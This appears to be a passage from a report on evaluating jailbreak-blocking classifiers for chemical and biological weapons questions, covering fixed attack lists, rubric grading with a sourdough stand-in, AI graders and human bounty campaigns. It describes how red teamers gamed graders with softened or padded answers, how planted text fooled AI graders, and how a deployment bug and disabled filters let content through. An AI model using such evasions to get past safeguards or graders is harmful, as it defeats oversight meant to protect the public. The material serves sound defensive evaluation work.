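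A fixed list is also good at catching regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work, because its prompts stay the same. The developer can run the list before and after retraining a classifier and look at each prompt that the classifier used to block and now lets through. An adaptive test is less suited to this because a change in its result may come from the attackers doing better or worse than last time.

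Conley and Chang propose a rule of this kind. It would hold a new release for review if the success rate rose by more than three percentage points on any of the prompt types or subjects that had caused the most failures. They chose three points because the margin of error for a model's single-prompt score was at most 2.11 points. That margin applies to all 2,006 prompts, however, and a subset has a wider one. The usual approximation for a 95% margin is

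1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the success rate and n the number of prompts. With 100 prompts and a success rate of 30%, the margin is about nine points, so a rise of three points could easily be noise. Checking the individual prompts that changed would be more informative than applying the threshold alone.

Fixed lists also help developers compare components or settings. Cisco's single prompts succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 34% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 24% with it on, a difference well outside the margin of error. Luo and Han used five representative attacks to compare filters that read a model's output together with the user's request. One filter reduced attack success by 67%, another by 71%, and the two together by 84%. Adding two more raised the reduction only to 88%. A developer could use such results to decide which filters are worth their running costs before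 asking a red team to attack the most promising combination.

These comparisons hold for the attacks on the list, but an adaptive attacker might reverse them. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on models without added defences, which they acknowledge may have missed attacks aimed at particular defences. Their strongest combination of defences reduced attack success on GPT-5.4-mini by 100%. The open-source pipeline in *STACK* had a similar result before someone designed an attack for it.

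A list also stops being useful once every system does well on it. In Luo and Han's trial runs, the most advanced commercial models blocked nearly all the attacks, so too few succeeded to measure how much an added defence would help. Evaluators can add new red-team attempts to a list, but these also begin to lose their value when the developer trains on them. An evaluator who reports a score from a fixed list should therefore state when the attacks were collected, which system they were written for and whether the developer has since used them in training.

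## Choosing the test questions and grading the answers

Fixed lists and live red teams both require test questions and a rule for deciding which answers count as failures. The requirement for the sourdough ban includes eight target questions and half the helpful-only model's level of detail, so an evaluator has to choose the questions and a way to measure detail. A mistake in either choice can make a classifier look stronger or weaker than it is.

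### Target questions

A target question should concern something a real attacker would need help with. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that malicious actors would need answered before a model could give them a real advantage. In the sourdough example, "What is a starter?" would be a poor choice because the answer is in any cookbook. "Why has my starter stopped rising?" is better because beginners often get stuck there. To find such questions in a weapons domain, the evaluator needs specialists who know where a novice would fail.

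The evaluator also has to give the questions to red teamers, sometimes to hundreds of people. Sharma and colleagues therefore used ten "non-infohazardous" questions, meaning that someone could read them without learning anything dangerous. The grading rubric is more sensitive because it lists parts of the answer. Red teamers in the 2025 programme learned which of their answers had passed, but not what scores the answers received.

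Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of their eight questions partway through their work. They gave red teamers the old questions and rubrics as examples, and the quality of submissions improved. This is a sensible use for retired questions, but the systems are harder to compare because the later ones faced different questions and better-prepared attackers.

Questions also differ greatly in difficulty. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of the 2025 programme included 85 reports. Attackers succeeded on the hardest of the ten questions in four of them (about 5%) and on the easiest in over 30 (over 35%). In a test with nine questions like the easiest and one like the hardest, the average success rate would be about a third. With nine hard questions and one easy one, it would be about 8% for the same classifier and attackers. An average therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports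 the result for each question.

A project that needs every step to work may fail on its hardest question. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of ten detailed answers in a row is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation treats all steps as equally difficult, which the programme's own results contradict. It also treats success on each step as independent of the others, but a jailbreak that works on one question will often work on similar ones, so the real chance could be much higher.

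A question can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The main model may be weak in the subject, or the rubric may require unusual detail. The evaluator can check for this by asking the system the same question with the classifier switched off.

### Grading with a rubric

Rubric grading scores an answer by how many expected items it contains. Sharma and colleagues first ask a helpful-only model each target question five times. For each answer, a language model lists the key phrases and groups them into topics, so that three names for the same tool earn only one point. It leaves out words from the question, and usually common knowledge and safety advice. The model then merges the five lists, keeping mainly the topics that most of the answers share. A typical answer has between 8 and 18 topics.

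The helpful-only answers are the baseline. On average they cover α of the topics in the merged rubric, usually about two-thirds, because no single answer includes every topic.

To grade a red teamer's result, a language model first turns any disguised or foreign-language text into plain English. The grader then marks each topic as present or absent and adds up the points. A separate filter discards refusals.

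Suppose one target question is "How do I bake a sourdough loaf?" and its rubric has 12 topics. The table shows invented grades for three answers. Answer A replies briefly to the question as asked. Answer B is a recipe for ordinary yeast bread, which the ban doesn't cover. Answer C contains only two facts about starters.

| Topic | Phrase that earns the point | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of starter | "20% of the flour's weight" | Yes | No | Yes |
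| Sign that the starter is ready | "doubled in size" | No | No | Yes |
| Amount of water | "70% of the flour's weight" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of salt | "2% of the flour's weight" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rest before adding salt | "30 minutes" | No | No | No |
| Folding the dough | "every half-hour" | No | No | No |
| First rise | "4–6 hours at room temperature" | Yes | No | No |
| Shaping | "a tight ball" | No | Yes | No |
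| Second rise | "overnight in the fridge" | No | No | No |
| Cutting the top | "with a sharp blade" | No | Yes | No |
| Oven temperature | "230–250 °C" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steam | "a lidded pot" | No | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **5** | **6** | **2** |

Answer B gets the highest score, although it never mentions a starter. Answer C scores only two points, but an experienced baker who had never used a starter might find it the most useful of the three. Every topic counts equally, so the score doesn't depend on which ones the reader was missing.

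The score also measures similarity to the helpful-only model's answers, which can be wrong. If most of its five answers give the same wrong oven temperature, that temperature goes into the rubric and a correct answer may lose a point.

### Where to set the pass mark

The pass mark is a fraction of the baseline α, rounded up. If the helpful-only answers in the bread example cover 8 topics on average, the fractions used in published work give the following pass marks.

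| Pass mark | Where developers used it | Topics needed | Answers that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of α, and at least two topics | Automated tests by Sharma and colleagues | 2 | A, B and C |
| Half of α | Both teams' bounty programmes | 4 | A and B |
| Three-quarters of α (a "strong pass") | Bonus payments by Cunningham and colleagues | 6 | B |
| All of α (similar detail) | A stricter analysis of the 2025 reports | 8 | None |

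An answer can meet the "half the detail" threshold with only about a third of the rubric's topics, because α is about two-thirds of the rubric. In the automated tests, an answer needed only about a sixth of the topics, but a language model also had to classify it as a real answer to the original question.

A low pass mark is useful for showing that a classifier withstood the attacks, because if nobody reaches it, nobody has reached a higher one. It is less useful for estimating how much help attackers got. In the 2025 programme, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at half the detail, but none answered more than five at similar detail.

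The stricter figure may understate what the red teamers could have achieved. Sharma and colleagues paid them for reaching half the detail, so they had little reason to improve an answer that had already passed. Cunningham and colleagues later multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional strong pass. Evaluators who plan to report results at a high threshold should also pay for answers that reach it.

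### Answers that score well without helping

Sharma and colleagues examined the most successful reports from 2025 and found that red teamers had mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. Some had softened the question until it looked harmless and earned points for topics that the harmless and harmful answers share, as answer B does. Others had made the model write so much that parts of the text matched the rubric. Many of the high-scoring answers lacked the context that someone would need to act on them. Sharma and colleagues concluded that attackers tend to target the weakest part of a system, which in this case was the evaluation.

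The grader's instructions partly explain why long answers did well. The grader must give credit for a listed topic anywhere in the text, even among irrelevant material, so that nobody can hide a real answer from it. This rule also rewards an answer that touches on everything. The automated tests used a final check that addresses this problem, but the bounty programme did not. Sharma and colleagues found that counting topics and judging the whole answer in separate steps produced fewer false alarms.

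*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes a similar error, in which a model asked about physical assault wrote about assault on the internet instead. Earlier grading methods would have counted this as a success. The paper proposes comparing each answer with a reference answer to the original question. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes another method, which splits the request into sub-questions and gives the important ones more weight. In the bread example, the evaluator could give three points each to the two topics about starters and the two about rising times. Answer A would then score 9 out of 20, and B and C would score 6 each.

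An evaluator can check for this weakness before the red team starts by grading a good answer to a similar but harmless question. If an ordinary bread recipe earns six points when the pass mark is four, the rubric needs changing. Dismissing every softened question would be a mistake, though, because Anthropic's own list of routes to misuse includes harmless-looking questions. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics did not reliably separate harmless knowledge from usable information, and may have been too lenient on some answers and too strict on others.

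A red teamer who wants a bounty also has a motive to mislead the grader directly. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 methods of planting text in poor answers to raise the scores that AI graders gave them, using harmless tasks such as translation and coding. Many of the methods worked across several tasks and graders. They also tested eight defences, and none was best on all three measures of protection, accuracy with honest answers and cost. The results depended heavily on the grader and the wording of its instructions, and stronger reasoning models were not consistently harder to fool.

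In the 2025 programme, red teamers had to supply an identifier for each exchange. If a report passed on at least two questions, Sharma and colleagues retrieved the original exchanges and regraded them. This guards against edited transcripts, but text planted in a genuine answer would still reach the grader.

### Attacks that damage the answers

As Claude Opus 4's lower science scores under attack showed, a jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named this loss and defined it as

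tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the percentage by which a jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy, relative to its accuracy without safeguards. The jailbroken accuracy excludes questions that the model still refuses. One attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, a tax of about 56%, and another reduced it to 49%, a tax of about 34%.

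It is difficult to measure how much less accurate a jailbreak makes a model's answers to real weapons questions, because few people have the expertise to judge them. Nikolić and colleagues instead made models refuse harmless mathematics or biology questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models and checked whether their answers were right. The loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92% in mathematics, even among attacks that were about equally good at getting past the refusals.

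Newer models lose much less performance when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. For each attack, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

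The loss averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on biology questions that mostly test recall. In a preliminary experiment in which the model worked as an agent, it averaged 40%. The multiple-choice results might therefore understate the loss for a novice who needs help with a long procedure.

An average over 28 attacks is still the wrong figure for a safety case, because most of those attacks don't defeat current classifiers. The attack that best evaded the deployed classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's performance by just 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume in safety cases that jailbreaks will meaningfully reduce a model's performance. An evaluator should grade the answers that each successful attack gets from the model awaiting release, without assuming a performance loss measured on an older model. The same attack may get a failing answer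 from one model and a passing answer from its successor, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

### How far to trust an AI grader

Red-team campaigns produce too many answers for people to read, so AI graders assess most of them. The easiest method is to count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* points out that a model can avoid refusing and still give no useful help. More demanding methods depend on the grader's judgement, which varies greatly between models.

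In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight AI graders the same 900 answers and the same instructions to label each one as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the grader. Small models did worst, usually labelling harmful answers as evasions, especially when the harmful content was inside a story or historical account. An evaluator using one of these graders could conclude that a classifier had stopped nearly everything when it hadn't.

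High overall agreement can hide a grader's failure to use one of the labels. On another 900 answers, one small grader never used the compliance label, yet it agreed with the reference grader 78% of the time. Since the reference grader labelled only 14% of the answers as compliance, a grader that missed all of them could still have agreed on 86%. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each grader used each label, which requires no extra grading and would have shown that the small grader never used the compliance label.

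After Bin Safi removed the three weakest graders, the highest compliance rate among the rest was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set of answers. People who read a sample from the first set found more compliance than the reference grader, 27.1% against 16.5%. The sample was small and the readers used a slightly different set of labels, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

AI graders can also exaggerate an attack's success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four openly available graders with human labels on answers to jailbreak attempts. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders were right only slightly more often than chance. For some kinds of request, they were nearly unanimous and wrong, so a majority vote would not fix these errors.

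This result needn't contradict Bin Safi's. The human labellers saw only answers that another AI grader had already flagged as harmful, so the study could reveal many false alarms but could not estimate how many harmful answers that grader had missed. The four graders were also fairly small specialised models, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well a leading model would grade with a detailed rubric.

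False alarms matter most when attackers make many attempts. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several apparent successes for each request before concluding that an attack works. It also recommends multiplying the reported attack success rate by the grader's precision, the share of its apparent successes that people confirm. If the reported rate is 40% and people confirm half of a sample of the apparent successes, the corrected rate is 20%. The correction accounts for false alarms but not for successes the grader missed.

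Rubrics make grading easier by replacing one broad verdict with many narrow ones. They seem to work best when each item is a yes-or-no question. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which covers AI-written research reports, graders' agreement with people was 0.72 to 0.76 on yes-or-no items, where 1 is perfect. Allowing partial credit lowered agreement by about 20 percentage points. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and Tang, 2026) found the same pattern in students' short answers. Neither study involved jailbreaks, so an evaluator should expect lower agreement on disguised or distorted answers.

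Grading the same answer repeatedly measures consistency, not accuracy. The best grader in *Rubricon* (2026) agreed with itself on 97.2% of rubric items over eight runs, but a grader that repeats the same mistake would also look consistent. To check accuracy, the evaluator has to compare the grader's marks with people's. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of safety and privacy advice, had its grader explain each mark. Where the grader interpreted an item differently from the researchers, they rewrote the item, and they continued until agreement stopped improving.

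The comparison should use difficult cases, since almost any grader can recognise a plain refusal. *JailMeter* (2026) provides 330 human-labelled answers for this purpose, none of them refusals. A CBRN evaluator would need a similar set of CBRN answers.

### When experts should read the answers

Experts should read every answer behind a serious finding to judge whether the content is correct and whether it would help the attacker named in the requirement, because counting topics can't establish either. This is practical because serious findings are rare. Cunningham and colleagues recorded 21 high-risk vulnerabilities across four systems, so eight questions per vulnerability would produce at most 168 answers.

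Answers near the pass mark also need an expert, because one or two wrong marks could change the result. In the bread example, Answer A passes by a single point when the pass mark is half the detail. Deng and colleagues also studied a rule that sets aside answers that receive different grades when graded repeatedly. Such a rule catches answers that the grader marks inconsistently, but misses those it consistently gets wrong.

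To find those errors, experts should read a random sample of the answers that got past the classifier and the grader marked harmless. If they read n such answers and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. For 100 answers that is 3%, so 10,000 such answers could still include up to 300 harmful ones.

People disagree about hard cases too. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of AI-written biomedical evidence, had two biotechnology students and two AI graders assess 100 answers, many chosen for their difficulty, and agreement among the four was low. The researchers based their main results on the answers that both students rated the same, and did not use an AI grader to settle the rest. In a CBRN evaluation, two experts should likewise grade independently, and the evaluator should report how often they disagreed. If a disputed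 answer would decide whether the classifier meets its requirement, it is safer to count that answer as a failure until the experts resolve the disagreement.

The evaluator should settle on the grader, its instructions and the pass mark before the red team starts, and regrade the saved answers if any of these three later changes. Bin Safi recommends publishing the grader's exact version and the full rubric with every result. A CBRN rubric is too sensitive to publish, but the developer can disclose the grader, the pass mark and the number of items, and let trusted outside reviewers inspect the rubric.

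## Running a human red-team campaign

After fixing the questions and the pass mark, the evaluator has to find people to attack the classifier and decide how they will work. Each decision makes the test harsher or milder than real use. The test is harsher if its attackers have advantages that real ones would lack, such as feedback from a grader on whether an answer is good enough, and milder if they lack something a real attacker could have, such as six months to work on the problem. Testers' failure to break the classifier is good evidence for it if the test was harsh, but may mean very little if the test was mild.

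The bounty programme that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 is a useful example because they described most of these decisions. Anthropic ran it for two months in 2024 with HackerOne, a company that manages paid searches for software flaws. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single one that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten CBRN questions. A prototype pair of classifiers protected the model. Testers could earn up to $15,000 for a report. Anthropic received 113 reports and paid $95,000 in total, but no report contained a universal jailbreak.

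### Whom to recruit

Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Applicants described their jailbreaking experience and answered open-ended questions, and Claude 3 Opus scored the answers for effort, skill and ethics. The people invited ranged from newcomers to full-time bounty hunters, and most had jailbroken models before.

Of the 405 people invited, Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active, meaning that they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. Someone could meet that standard in an afternoon, but the number of active testers still reflects the size of the search better than the number of invitations, which is more than twice as large.

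Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task. If the active testers did nearly all of this work, they averaged about 26 hours each. Anthropic estimated that in a later public challenge with different classifiers, each of the four people who answered every question needed at least 33 hours. The average tester in the bounty programme may therefore have stopped before a successful attacker would have finished. Ten people working 472 hours each would have reached the same total, but each would have had far more time to develop a difficult attack.

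Recruiting experienced jailbreakers makes the test harder than an attack by a typical novice. Screening recruits for ethics could make the test easier by excluding people who resemble real attackers, but an evaluator can hardly avoid screening, and honest people can have the same skills.

Confidentiality rules may also keep some good testers away. Anthropic's current *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement and bars them from publishing a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) requires one too. Such rules prevent working jailbreaks from spreading, but they give academics who need to publish their findings less reason to join.

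### What to tell the testers

Anthropic described the system's architecture to its testers, which made the test harsher than an attack by someone who knows nothing about the defence. The test was close to realistic for a patient attacker, who could read the published research and learn the rest by trial and error. Testers with only a few weeks don't have time for that, so a test that withheld the information would mostly measure how quickly they could rediscover it.

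The testers also knew the ten target questions, whereas a real novice would have to work out what to ask. An evaluator can't easily remove this advantage, because the grader needs a rubric for each question. If testers also saw the current rubrics, they could more easily earn points without getting a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues shared retired questions and their rubrics, which didn't reveal how the grader would mark the new questions.

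Testers need to know whether the defence will change while they attack it. Participants in Anthropic's current programme use a free version of the latest model with the same classifiers as the public product. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report adds that the company can monitor their attempts and train on them. This is sensible for a permanent programme, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because a jailbreak that works one day may fail a few days later. For a test before release, the evaluator should keep the classifier fixed or record which version each attempt faced.

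### Feedback and retries

In the bounty programme, testers could query the model as often as they liked, but for most of the programme they could revise and resubmit each report only once. Before revising, they learned which answers in their first submission had at least half as much detail as a helpful-only model's.

Sharma and colleagues think even this limited feedback made the test harsher than real use. A novice who got a plausible answer from a jailbroken model would have no expert to grade it and could test it only by following the instructions. The comparison is less clear for an attacker with scientific training, who could judge each answer immediately, while the testers had to wait for a verdict on a whole report.

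Feedback can make a large difference. In the public challenge, the people who got through all eight questions needed at least 40 rounds of automatic grading on the sixth. With only one retry, they might have given up on that question or submitted an answer that narrowly failed.

The right amount of feedback depends on the requirement. If the attacker in the sourdough requirement has no baking training, even one retry is generous. If the requirement covered a team with a baker, the evaluator should either provide quick, repeated grading or put a baker on the red team. When in doubt, giving more feedback is safer, because a classifier that withstands a harder test would probably withstand an easier one.

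### What to pay for

The $95,000 that Anthropic paid was about $20 per estimated hour of work. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester in a later bounty would earn $520 an hour if they took 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak and received the maximum of $26,000. But a tester who expected a 5% chance of success would expect only $26 an hour, and might choose easier work. Low expected pay makes a test less demanding, because a real attacker may have a stronger motive than money.

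Maximum payments have since risen. Anthropic's programme terms offer up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and its February 2026 risk report gives a maximum of $45,000. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic also watches black markets for jailbreaks that sell for more than its bounty, since people who can get a higher price there have less reason to report what they find.

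Testers also aim for the exact result that earns the money. The bounty programme paid for answers with half the detail, so testers had little reason to go further. In the public challenge, passing answers averaged no more than 0.2 points above the minimum on six of the eight questions. On the fourth question, for instance, people needed 6 points and averaged 6.2, while answers from a helpful-only model averaged 8.25. Anthropic treats this gap as some evidence that jailbreaks make answers worse, but acknowledges that people probably scored lower mainly because they moved on as soon as they passed.

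A developer also has to decide how much to pay for partial success. Under a sliding scale, testers who jailbreak only some of the questions still earn something, which keeps more of them involved and reveals weaknesses that an all-or-nothing prize would miss. But it can also reward them for collecting easy partial results. Cunningham and colleagues kept the sliding scale but moved money from less universal attacks to more universal ones.

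A strict winning condition can make a test much easier for the classifier to pass, which is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required a single prompt that would get all ten of its questions answered from a clean chat. A real attacker could reword the prompt for each question, so even if nobody wins, participants might still have been able to get all ten answers that way.

The result of Anthropic's 2024 programme also depends on its winning condition, which counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew answers to all ten questions. Nine reports had answers to at least seven questions at half the detail, and they might have counted if the definition had required only a majority. Sharma and colleagues had good reason to discount many of those answers, because the participants had exploited the grading, but an evaluator should still report near misses with the headline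 result.

### Recording effort

Sharma and colleagues estimated the testers' hours from usage logs. They divided the programme into time slots of equal length and counted a tester as working for the whole of any slot in which that person sent at least one query. The estimate is then

T = d × N

where d is the length of a slot and N is the number of active slots, added up over all testers.

The slot length d has a large effect on the estimate. Suppose someone attacking the sourdough ban sends queries at 9:02, 9:04, 9:31 and 10:10. Three slots are active whether slots last five minutes or half an hour, but the estimate is 15 minutes in the first case and 90 minutes in the second. The longer estimate is more accurate if the person spent the gaps planning the next attempt rather than taking a break.

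To choose the slot length d, Sharma and colleagues asked testers during the programme how many hours they had worked, and 69 replied. They picked the value that brought the estimate for those 69 people closest to the hours they reported, then applied it to everyone. They paid $50 for each reply and told testers in the instructions that the payment didn't depend on the number of hours reported.

They measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping, drawing 100,000 random samples from the survey replies and choosing a new d for each. To check that the resulting range was wide enough, they randomly split the 69 people into groups of 45 and 24, chose d using the first group, and compared the predicted range with the total hours the second group reported. They did this 1,000 times and set the range so that it contained the reported total in 90% of the splits.

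This check made the interval much wider. A standard 90% interval would have used the 5th to the 95th percentile of the bootstrap estimates, but Sharma and colleagues had to use about the 0.05th to the 99.95th. The final estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's summary, "over 3,000 hours", uses the cautious lower end of that interval.

The interval doesn't account for people exaggerating their hours. If all 69 had overstated their work by a fifth, the check would still have passed and the estimate would have been too high. Automated queries were a smaller concern. When Sharma and colleagues left out queries that arrived too fast for a person to have sent, the estimate changed by less than 150 hours.

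Cunningham and colleagues used the same general method with five-minute slots to estimate that red teamers spent 1,736 hours on their final system. This estimate is directly comparable with the earlier 4,720 hours only if the earlier slots were also about five minutes long. The red teamers made about 198,000 attempts, or one every half-minute, so scripts probably sent many of them. Because a script can make far more attempts in an hour than a person typing, the evaluator should record the number of queries and the use of automation as well as the hours, and show how the hours were spread across testers.

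Rules about whose work counts can also distort the total. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from people whom the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time, to exclude anyone using the free access for other purposes. Sharma and colleagues also required blocks before counting a tester as active. Both counts could therefore exclude a tester whose first idea worked immediately, so the excluded accounts are worth checking for successful attacks.

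### How far the bounty result goes

HackerOne's reviewers marked 17 of the 113 reports as not applicable. Sharma and colleagues removed nine more that targeted the wrong domain and two that later submissions had replaced, leaving 85. An evaluator should plan for a similar amount of sorting.

Real attackers can combine several jailbreaks, so Sharma and colleagues also pooled each tester's reports and kept the best result on every question. Even then, no tester got answers to more than six of the ten questions with detail similar to a helpful-only model's. This is stronger evidence than the absence of a universal jailbreak, because it also covers attackers who use a different method for each question. It doesn't cover teams whose members share what they find, since the analysis pooled results by person.

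The larger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no developer could have released it. A classifier that blocks so much will stop many attacks simply because it blocks almost anything near the subject. Sharma and colleagues later built a version that refused about 1.74% of traffic. When they ran a sample of the saved red-team prompts against it, fewer succeeded than against the prototype. But the testers had written those prompts for the prototype, and nobody in the programme had attacked the new version. The 4,720 hours of red-teaming therefore didn't test the version that was closer to release.

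### Attacking the system that people will use

One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on the deployment bug. The output classifier correctly flagged the answer, but the surrounding software was slow to stop it and let through up to 128 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, after the flag.

Sharma and colleagues left this report out when they concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Leaving it out is fair if the claim is about the classifier, but the report counts as a failure if the claim is about the whole system, because a real attacker would have had the answers. An evaluator should record such a result under the system requirement, have the developer fix the software, and ask the testers to attack it again.

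The evaluator also has to check that the classifier runs everywhere people can reach the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered its biological classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access in that period. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic reached no reviewer.

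Anthropic later had a model search the conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 62, not counting those from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read them all and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the gap had lasted eleven months while bounty hunters were attacking the same kind of classifier elsewhere. The bounty hunters could not have found the gap, because the classifiers were running on the version of the model their accounts used.

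Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described regular tests that sent identical prompts to its own platform and to Amazon's and Google's, to confirm that all three blocked the same content. This is a good check, but the report omitted contractor platforms as a source of risk. Before a campaign starts, the evaluator should ask the developer for a list of every route to the model, including internal ones, and test each one with a few prompts that the classifier should block.

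### The public demonstration of February 2025

After the bounty programme ended, Anthropic opened a different set of classifiers to the public for a week. These covered only chemical weapons and again protected a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table compares the two campaigns, using figures from Sharma and colleagues and from Anthropic's account of the public demonstration.

| | Bounty programme | Public demonstration |
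|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Testers | 183 active, by invitation | 339 who passed at least one question, open to anyone |
| Questions | Ten | Eight |
| Feedback | Pass or fail on each answer, usually one retry | Automatic grader, used repeatedly |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One, and one borderline case |

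Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's jailbreak borderline because the participant had to supply part of the answer to the last question and make substantial changes for some other questions. The other two used methods that didn't meet its definition of a universal jailbreak.

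If Anthropic had ended the demonstration after five days, it could truthfully have reported that more than 300 people had found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately kept the classifiers the same from the fifth day to the seventh. Every successful participant needed at least 33 hours, so a five-day test would have been too short for most people with jobs. Prize money may also have mattered, since Anthropic announced the $10,000 and $20,000 prizes only on the third day.

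The table counts the 339 people who got past at least one question. Anthropic chose this group to represent people with some jailbreaking experience. In all, 13,960 people tried the demonstration, for a combined total of over 10,000 hours. Either number of people can be misleading on its own, since the larger group includes many who tried a few prompts and left.

The automatic grader also made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions, and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if it had run the grader again. Most people resubmitted, and Anthropic regraded the answers of the two who had passed seven questions but not the eighth. Such errors would matter more in a campaign that allowed only one retry.

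Anthropic considers the demonstration harsher on the classifiers than real use because of the instant grading and because it did not respond to attacks as they happened. In ordinary operation, it could have retrained the classifiers after investigating users who repeatedly triggered them. The one universal jailbreak, which took a week to find, is still a failure of the classifiers, but these differences are a good reason not to treat it as proof that a novice would have succeeded.

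The demonstration also gives a rough idea of how little a search by 183 people can rule out. One universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a success rate of about 0.3%. If each tester in the bounty programme had had the same chance, the probability that all 183 would fail is

(1 − 1/339)¹⁸³ ≈ 58%

The two campaigns used different classifiers, questions and rules, so this doesn't estimate how robust the prototype was. It shows that a campaign of this size will often miss a weakness that only one person in several hundred can find.

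### Bounty hunters and experts

Cunningham and colleagues changed the protocol during the 2026 study to get more out of their testers. At first, participants received credits to pay for their queries, but for the last two systems they used a free version of the model, which made it easier to keep trying. The maximum reward rose to $35,000, with extra money for more detailed answers. Participants also had to document how they developed each attack and estimate how long it took. Most of these changes made the test harsher, and the better records made it easier to tell how much work an attack required.

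Even under the new rules, no bounty hunter found a single jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it. The study mentions these experts only in a footnote, which attributes their success to automated tools and substantial effort but doesn't give their number, hours or pay, so readers can't tell whether skill, tools or time made the difference. Because both groups attacked the same system, the bounty hunters' failure didn't mean that no universal jailbreak existed.

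The study's final system, which used a probe as its first stage, did better against bounty hunters than any of the others. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether experts outside the bounty had the same opportunity to attack it, so the result is good evidence of improvement against bounty hunters but much weaker evidence of improvement against experts.

Anthropic seems to accept that its bounty participants can miss jailbreaks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, quotes a plan to develop internal red-teaming until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the bounty participants combined. In its February report, Anthropic was similarly cautious about its contractors' search of private online spaces. They had found no universal jailbreaks there, but the company could not tell whether there were none or the contractors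 had failed to get into the right places.

A result of "none found" depends on the searchers as well as the system, so an evaluator should report both. For the sourdough classifier, the report could say: "Forty bounty hunters spent an estimated 900 hours on version 3, with one retry per report, and the most persistent spent 60 hours. Two specialists with automated tools spent another 150 hours each. Nobody got more than three of the eight questions answered at half the helpful-only model's level of detail." A reader worried about a specialist with 500 hours to spare can then see that nobody has tested for that.

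## Outside testers and automated attack suites

A developer that runs its own red-team campaign chooses the testers, decides how long they work and controls which results it publishes. With outside testers, the developer no longer makes all of those choices. Because outside testers didn't build the classifier, they are less likely to share its designers' assumptions about how an attack will look. Some have spent years attacking leading models and are more skilled than most bounty hunters. Outside testers can also test several companies' models under the same rules, which shows whether a result is good by industry standards.

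Outsiders still depend on the developer for anything beyond ordinary access, and they may have only a few days to work.

### How much expert time a jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute's red team poses as attackers and works with leading developers to find weaknesses in their safeguards. In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the team reports finding a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The jailbroken answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

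Given that record, an evaluator should assume that a universal jailbreak exists and ask how much work it would take to find one. The Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and over 7 hours in the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

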